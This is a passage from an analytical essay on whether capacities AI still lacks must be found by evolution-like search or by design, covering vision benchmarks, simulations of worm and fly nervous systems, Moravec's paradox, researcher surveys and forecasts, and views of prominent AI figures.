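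By November 2026, the gap had shrunk considerably. *ResVision* (2026) describes a method that enlarges images according to their detail and lets a model zoom in. Without retraining, this raised the BabyVision score of Kimi K3, an openly released Chinese model, from about 55% to about 80%. The model already had part of the capacity, but the way it received the images had hidden this.

A counting experiment from the same project helps explain how. A model of this type cuts an image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a visual token. The researchers drew strips with 6 to 20 small objects spread across ten tokens. The model Qwen 3.8 counted correctly at least 93% of the time with six or eight objects, 27% of the time with ten, and never with twelve or more. Yet a simple classifier trained on the same tokens recovered every count in the test. The information had reached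 the model, but the part that produces language couldn't use it.

Zooming in can also make things worse. When Qwen 3.8 was shown only an enlarged detail, it could place it in the whole scene just 40 to 58% of the time, compared with 72% when it was shown the whole picture as well. *ResVision* therefore supplies both, which is a designed remedy for a fault the researchers had diagnosed.

It did not fix everything. The four models in the study still averaged only about 51% on puzzles that involve following lines and paths. Models also make mistakes on simple visual tasks other than puzzles. *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (2026) lists September results from PerceptionBench, a test of basic visual skills, on which GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 55.5% of questions about depth and 76.7% of questions about where things are.

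Rasheed and colleagues found that the newer GPT-6 Astra came much closer to human performance. Their benchmarks included BabyVision, but they combined the results by skill and gave no separate BabyVision score. Astra scored 96.0% on two-dimensional spatial reasoning, compared with 95.8% for people. It scored 86.1% on telling apart very similar things, where people scored 96.5%, and 82.7% on counting, where people scored 94.0%. The other models were mostly well behind Astra.

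In January, these puzzles looked like an excellent counter-case, because they were easy to measure and the companies involved had spent heavily on vision. Ten months later, they look more like machine vision around 1970, when a problem with the equipment was enough to explain the failure. Line-following is the most important part to watch, because the third test will have a different result if models still fail at it with clear images of every line and plenty of training.

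### A worm's wiring diagram

In 1986, researchers in Cambridge published a map of the roughly 7,000 connections between the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans*. Forty years later, no simulation reproduces all of the worm's behavior, which includes crawling, laying eggs, finding food by smell and learning which smells to avoid. Critics sometimes ask how engineers can hope to build a human-level mind when they can't fully simulate a worm.

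Simulations do reproduce parts of the worm's behaviour. In December 2024, researchers in Beijing published BAAIWorm, which connects a detailed model of 136 of its neurons to a soft simulated body. The simulated worm moves towards food in zigzags, much as a real one does. The researchers used gradient descent to set the strengths of the connections, because the map doesn't include them.

For many connections, the map also doesn't show whether one neuron excites the next or quiets it. In 2023, Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues at Princeton stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and measured the responses of others, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The responses often differed from what the wiring predicted, partly because neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they aren't connected to. A simulation built only from the map lacks those signals, however well it is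 programmed.

The fruit fly has a far larger brain, with about 139,000 neurons, and researchers published a full map of it in 2024. Philip Shiu and colleagues used this map to build a simulation with very simple neurons. When they stimulated the simulated neurons that sense sugar, the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts became active. About nine in ten of the predictions they checked, mostly about feeding and grooming, matched experiments on real flies.

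In March 2026, the company Eon Systems presented a video of a simulated fly whose body responded to a brain model of this kind. The brain model influenced what the fly did next, but separate controllers moved its legs. The simulation was therefore a partial copy of a fly, although some people online called it an uploaded fly.

Other researchers have reproduced a fly's movements without copying its brain. In 2025, Roman Vaxenburg and colleagues at the Janelia research campus and Google DeepMind built a detailed simulated body and trained ordinary neural networks to control it. The simulated fly walked and flew realistically, though its controllers contained nothing from the wiring diagram.

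This is why the worm is a poor test of whether people can design a capacity. Machines can already do most of what the worm can. For example, a small wheeled robot with two chemical sensors can steer towards a smell with a few lines of code. Researchers lack a faithful copy of how the worm does it, but engineers don't need one to build the ability.

Mineault and colleagues distinguish three levels for studying a brain: the problem it solves, the method it uses and the physical parts that carry out the method. They expect a simulation of all the parts to take many years to achieve and to use computation very inefficiently. But they warn that researchers who copy only the problem or the method might leave out a detail that turns out to be essential. The worm supports that warning, since the drifting chemicals were easy to overlook in a diagram.

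Combining copying with learning can supply some of what a wiring map lacks. In 2024, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues copied the wiring of the fly's motion-detection circuits and used gradient descent to learn the unknown connection strengths, training the network only to detect motion. The network correctly predicted the activity of many real neurons. This suggests that wiring is more informative when researchers also know what a circuit is for.

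The worm fails the second and third tests for a counter-case. Small academic groups and volunteers have done most of the work, and missing measurements are enough to explain why the copies are incomplete.

### Are older abilities harder to build?

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec gave a general reason to expect trouble with abilities like these. He observed that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but that giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old was difficult or impossible. He explained this contrast, now called Moravec's paradox, by noting that seeing and moving evolved much earlier than abstract reasoning. His explanation implies that older abilities should be harder to engineer.

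An ability that evolved long ago could be harder to engineer for two reasons. Long selection may have refined it into something with many parts that all matter. People also have no conscious access to how they see or walk, so they can't write the method down as rules. The second obstacle was serious in 1988, when many AI systems consisted of written rules, but it hardly matters for a network that learns from examples. If it was the main obstacle, the paradox should have weakened once learning replaced rules, and to a large extent it has.

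Of the four candidates, lasting learning fits Moravec's claim best. Worms, flies and people all learn from experience, so the ability is probably more than 500 million years old, and machines still do it badly. The children's puzzles fit poorly, because animals have been separating shapes and following movement for about as long, yet machines closed much of the gap within a year. The worm's behaviour is also ancient, but engineers can build the abilities involved and lack only a copy of the worm itself.

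Handling objects, compared with walking, is evidence against the claim. Vertebrates have walked on land for more than 350 million years, while primate hands are probably less than 100 million years old. If the claim were right, walking would be harder to engineer, but engineers achieved it first. In 2022, researchers in Zurich reported that their four-legged robot ANYmal had completed an hour-long mountain hike in about the time recommended for people. It had learned to walk in simulation, where a robot can practise a lot in little time, and a foot on rough ground is easier to simulate than fingers on a wet sponge.

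There are plainer exceptions. Solé and colleagues describe the slime mould *Physarum*, a giant single cell with no neurons, which can find short paths through a maze to food. They model its behaviour with an equation in which the flow through its tubes settles much as electric current does when it wastes the least power. This kind of problem-solving is very old, but finding the shortest path is a standard exercise for computing students. Machines could also recognise objects long before they could do research-level mathematics, which is a much more recent ability.

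The paradox may be appealing partly because people remember the surprising examples, such as a computer that plays chess but can't pick up a pawn. They rarely remark on old abilities that are easy to build, such as sensing heat, or recent ones that are hard to build, such as running a company.

The availability of records, quick scores and easy practice is a better explanation than age for the order in which AI gained capacities. It explains why walking came before handling objects, and why recognition came before mathematics, since labelled photographs were plentiful long before computers could check difficult proofs. It fits lasting learning less well. Records of conversations are abundant, but nobody can tell right away whether a change to a model's weights will still be useful next year.

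### What search would have to achieve

None of the four candidates has passed the fourth test. The results that would change this differ from case to case.

For lasting learning to be a counter-case, someone would have to evolve a learning rule that let a large network learn hundreds of skills in turn and keep them, while networks trained with the best designed rules, given the same data and computing power, forgot them. The rules that Wang and colleagues evolved for mazes are a small step in this direction, but their networks learned within one short life and didn't have to keep hundreds of skills.

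Search has come closer to passing the test with robot hands. In 2023, researchers at Nvidia and several universities described Eureka, which used the language model GPT-4 to write reward functions for simulated robots. Eureka kept the best function from each batch and had GPT-4 write improved versions of it. The resulting functions beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 tasks, and a simulated hand learned to spin a pen. This is evidence that evolutionary-style search can write better rewards than people do, but not that only search can produce dexterity, because reinforcement learning trained the hand and GPT-4 had learned about rewards from human writing. To pass the test, a system found by search would need to handle unfamiliar objects on a real robot where designed systems with the same body and data had failed.

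The children's puzzles would support the case for evolutionary search only if an evolved visual system could follow lines that designed systems with similar training could not. This may soon be impossible to test, because designed changes are already making AI better at these puzzles.

Researchers have used evolutionary search to model the worm. In 2013, Eduardo Izquierdo and Randall Beer started with part of its wiring diagram and evolved the unknown connection strengths until a simulated worm steered towards salt. Many different sets of strengths worked, so the search produced the behaviour without identifying how the real worm does it. Gradient descent has since produced similar results in other models, so search hasn't succeeded where design failed. Even if it had, we would have learned how to fit a model to an animal, but very little about how to obtain a capacity that machines lack.

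The lack of a passing case is only weak evidence against search, because hardly anyone has run these comparisons with a large budget on both sides. Lasting learning would be the easiest capacity to test first, because a computer can run and score the whole experiment without a robot or a worm, and both methods could start from the same trained model.

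## What researchers say in surveys and in their own words

Nobody has yet run large comparisons of design and search, so the judgement of people who build AI is another source of evidence. No large survey seems to have asked them whether the capacities AI still lacks must be found by a search like evolution's. The closest questions surveys have asked are whether present methods are enough and when machines will match people at work.

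### Three quarters against scaling

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed its community for a report on the future of AI research. Of the 475 people who took part, 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students, and 53% were in North America. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). Respondents chose which topics to answer, so fewer than 475 may have answered this question.

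The question covered all current approaches, not just the language models mentioned in the headline, and respondents had to decide for themselves what counted as a current approach. The survey took place between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when companies had just started using reinforcement learning to make language models reason at length. Two people who expected the same future could have given opposite answers, depending on whether they regarded this use of reinforcement learning as more scaling or as a new approach. All of them answered before machines began to succeed at research-level mathematics and unfamiliar games.

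The 76% who doubt scaling may also hold very different views of what would work. Some may expect a better design to succeed, others may think only evolutionary search will, and others may agree with Johannes Jaeger that no algorithm can have general intelligence.

Other answers suggest many of the doubters expect a better design. Just over 55% of respondents answered questions about reasoning, including what percentage of symbolic AI techniques human-level reasoning would require. Symbolic AI represents knowledge explicitly and manipulates it by rules. Of this group, 61.8% said at least 50%. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* presents the result as a call to combine neural networks with the older methods, which is also a proposal for human designers. The percentages are hard to interpret. For example, AlphaGo combined neural networks with a hand-written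 procedure for looking ahead, and it isn't clear what calling it 50% symbolic would mean.

AAAI did ask one question about evolution, which was whether artificial evolution is a promising route to embodied AI, meaning systems that perceive and act in the physical world. Of those who answered, 28% agreed and 7% strongly agreed. Only 31% of respondents took this set of questions, so the 35% amounts to about 50 people. AAAI warns that these respondents were self-selected, and people interested in robots and bodies may be friendlier to evolution than their colleagues. Calling evolution promising is also a much weaker claim than calling it necessary. Still, this is the most direct figure available, and it shows that a sizeable minority favour evolution in a field where present methods are fairly weak.

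### Forecasts of what other forecasters will say

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. Its experts take the task seriously, spending a median of 44 minutes on each survey over the first three rounds (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey round held from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercial system that does at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a 90th-percentile professional, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panelists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists, and the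 year they expected this if it happens. The median expert gave 80% and 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 80% and 2047.

The condition is easy to overlook. Multiplying the two expert medians gives

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4,

or roughly a 40% chance by 2050, and the same calculation with the experts' earlier date of 2039 gives about 20%. These are only approximate, because the median answers to separate questions need not come from the same people.

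Asking what other panelists will agree on removes the need for an official judge, but it can cause confusion. For example, someone who expects AGI in 2035 but thinks the other panelists will dispute it until 2045 should answer 2045. After readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* pointed out an error in how the institute had framed and reported an earlier question of this type, the institute revised its report.

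Small changes in a question's wording can affect forecasts more than any disagreement about AI does. In late 2023, AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When AI Impacts asked about every occupation instead, the 50% date was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the 69-year difference must come largely from how people react to the wording.

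Part of the 2026 forecast was nearly met before the survey closed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the longest software tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, measuring length by how long a human expert would need. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The median expert also gave a 50% chance of reaching eight hours by 2030, although that is less than one and a half doublings above the May result.

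In another 2026 report, on the future of AI research, the institute said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Because a computer can run and score software tasks very quickly, this is a good reason to expect earlier dates for software but a weaker one for capacities in general. The forecasters' dates could be too late for software tasks and about right, or even too early, for the rest.

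Individual forecasts also change considerably. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) notes that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two well-known forecasters, moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier again in 2026. Neither they nor the panel forecast how AGI would come about, so a panelist who said 2050 might have been imagining larger language models, an entirely new design or an evolved one.

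### "The log of the resources"

Individual researchers do give reasons, which makes their statements more useful here than the surveys. The most optimistic run the companies that build the largest models. In a blog post of February 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that the laws behind this hold over many orders of magnitude. As a formula,

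intelligence ≈ a × log₁₀(resources),

where a is a constant. Each tenfold increase in resources then adds the same amount, a, so progress continues for as long as someone can pay ten times more for the next step. A year later Altman was suggesting that early versions of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could arrive within a few years, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026).

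The word "intelligence" is the weak point, because the laws researchers have measured mostly describe loss. Yandex's team found that loss can be a poor guide to what a model can do.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, defended a similar view, the strong form of the argument from past success, in a podcast interview in February 2026. He said that clever new techniques matter far less than computation, the quantity and range of data, and a training goal that keeps benefiting from both. He also said that reinforcement learning was now producing the same steady gains that learning to predict text had produced earlier. Like Zador, he thought it misleading to compare a model's need for data with a person's, because training also does part of what evolution did for people. He expected engineers either to solve lasting learning within a year or two or to find that they could manage largely without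 it.

### Doubters who want a new design

Yann LeCun, who helped develop the convolutional network, said in a lecture in Paris on 16 September that large language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence (Alliancy, *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*, 2026). He thinks they learn to continue sequences of words without modelling what the words are about. He has also said that such systems "fool us into thinking they are smart" because they handle language so well (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026).

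LeCun often supports this with a calculation about children. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he estimates that the eyes send the brain about 2 million bytes a second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

A large language model's training text of 30 trillion tokens, at about 3 bytes each, is 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes, which is more than anyone could read. A small child has taken in about as much data through sight alone. The comparison overstates how much vision provides, since what the eyes send changes little from one moment to the next, but it is still a fair argument that text leaves out a lot.

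His alternative is a world model, a network that learns to predict what will happen in its surroundings. The version he favours, called JEPA, works roughly like this:

1. One network turns a video clip x into a list of numbers, s(x), and turns what happens next, y, into another list, s(y).
2. A second network, p, takes s(x) and tries to predict s(y).
3. Training reduces the squared difference between p(s(x)) and s(y).

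Because the system doesn't have to predict the picture itself, it can leave out details that nobody could foresee, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. But it could also reduce the difference to zero by giving every clip the same list, so the designers have to add something to prevent that.

This is a proposal for better design, and results so far are mixed. LeCun's former colleagues at Meta built V-JEPA2 on this principle. It learned less about simple physical events from children's videos than Aw and colleagues' network, which does predict the picture itself.

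Ilya Sutskever, one of the makers of AlexNet and later OpenAI's chief scientist, is a more surprising doubter because much of his reputation comes from scaling. In *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him what was missing, and he replied that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He expects the second to have the better career, and he thinks today's models are an extreme version of the first. Companies may make this worse by designing training tasks that resemble the tests they want their models to pass.

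He doubts that a hundred times more scale would transform everything, and calls the period from about 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling that is now giving way to another age of research. This is closer to Altman's formula than it sounds, because under that formula a hundredfold increase adds only two more steps of the same size. He and Altman disagree about whether two steps would be enough.

Sutskever also takes evolution seriously. He described a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever suspects that emotions contribute to a value function, the reinforcement learning term for an estimate of how well a task is going before it is finished. For example, a chess player who loses a piece knows that something went wrong before the game ends. If evolution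 built such a function into people, it is unclear whether training on text would recover it.

But he doesn't conclude that engineers need to repeat evolution. Later in the interview he said that inheritance could explain why people see and move so well, but not why they are so good at learning mathematics or programming, which are far too recent for selection to have prepared us for. He inferred that people have a better way of learning, and that their existence proves such a way is possible. That is encouraging for designers, since one general method should be easier to find than thousands of separate skills. The argument doesn't show how long evolution took to find that method.

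### Experience, squirrels and ghosts

Rich Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson", and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, argue in their 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience" that systems trained on human data can't go far beyond what people already know, and that high-quality human data is running out. They say agents should instead learn mainly from the results of their own actions, over long periods, with rewards taken from the world. For a user who wants to get fitter, for example, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps walked. Their main evidence is AlphaProof, a mathematics system from Google DeepMind. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by practising with a program that checks proofs.

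AlphaProof had a perfect checker and could practise at computer speed. The essay is less convincing about tasks where feedback takes years, though heart rate and sleep are examples of scores that nobody has to invent.

Sutton went further in a podcast interview that September. He said that a language model learns what a person would say but has no goal in the world that would let it discover it was wrong. He also said that animals don't learn from examples of correct behaviour, and he thought anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence. He suggested that language models could become the next case of his own lesson, in which systems full of human knowledge lose to systems that learn for themselves.

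Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, disagreed in an interview the following month. Like Zador, he pointed to inborn skill, using the example of a newborn zebra that runs after its mother within minutes. Engineers have no practical way to run the evolution that produced that skill, so they train networks on human text, which Karpathy called "crappy evolution". He said the result is more like a ghost than an animal, because it imitates what people have written and has no body or instincts.

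Karpathy considers the substitute crude partly because it gives a model many facts along with some general ability to solve problems, and he thinks the facts may get in the way. He would like to remove much of the memory and keep what he calls a cognitive core. He is also unenthusiastic about current forms of reinforcement learning, because a single score at the end of a long attempt is used to reward or punish every step, including the mistakes in an attempt that succeeded. He expected AGI to take about a decade, which he considered pessimistic by the standards of San Francisco but optimistic by those of its critics.

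Karpathy therefore agrees with Amodei that training on text does some of what evolution did, but he is much less impressed with the results. Of these researchers, he comes closest to saying that machines lack what evolution contributed. Even so, he expects people to make up for it through years of ordinary research.

### How much the opinions are worth

Most of these people have money or careers at stake. As Fortune (2025) noted, predictions like Altman's and Amodei's help justify hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on computers and energy. The doubters have interests too. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun left Meta to build world models at his own company. Sutskever's company has raised $3 billion (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025), and investors would have little reason to back it if larger versions of existing models were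 enough. University researchers, who made up most of AAAI's sample, can't afford to train the largest models and may prefer to believe that other approaches will matter.

The head of an AI company would probably be optimistic whatever the facts were, so that optimism is weak evidence. Statements against the speaker's interest are stronger evidence, but it's hard to be sure which those are. Amodei's recent call to slow the development of the most powerful models looks like one, but in the Paris lecture LeCun attributed such warnings partly to a wish to appear ethical and partly to a superiority complex.

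None of these prominent positions relies on evolutionary-style search, and its best-known advocates, such as Kenneth Stanley and Jeff Clune, are a small group by comparison. Other researchers may have concluded that search would take too much computation, but their views may also reflect what companies pay for and what students learn. Surveys of researchers can be a poor guide to what a method can do, as one taken in the 1970s would have been for multilayer neural networks.
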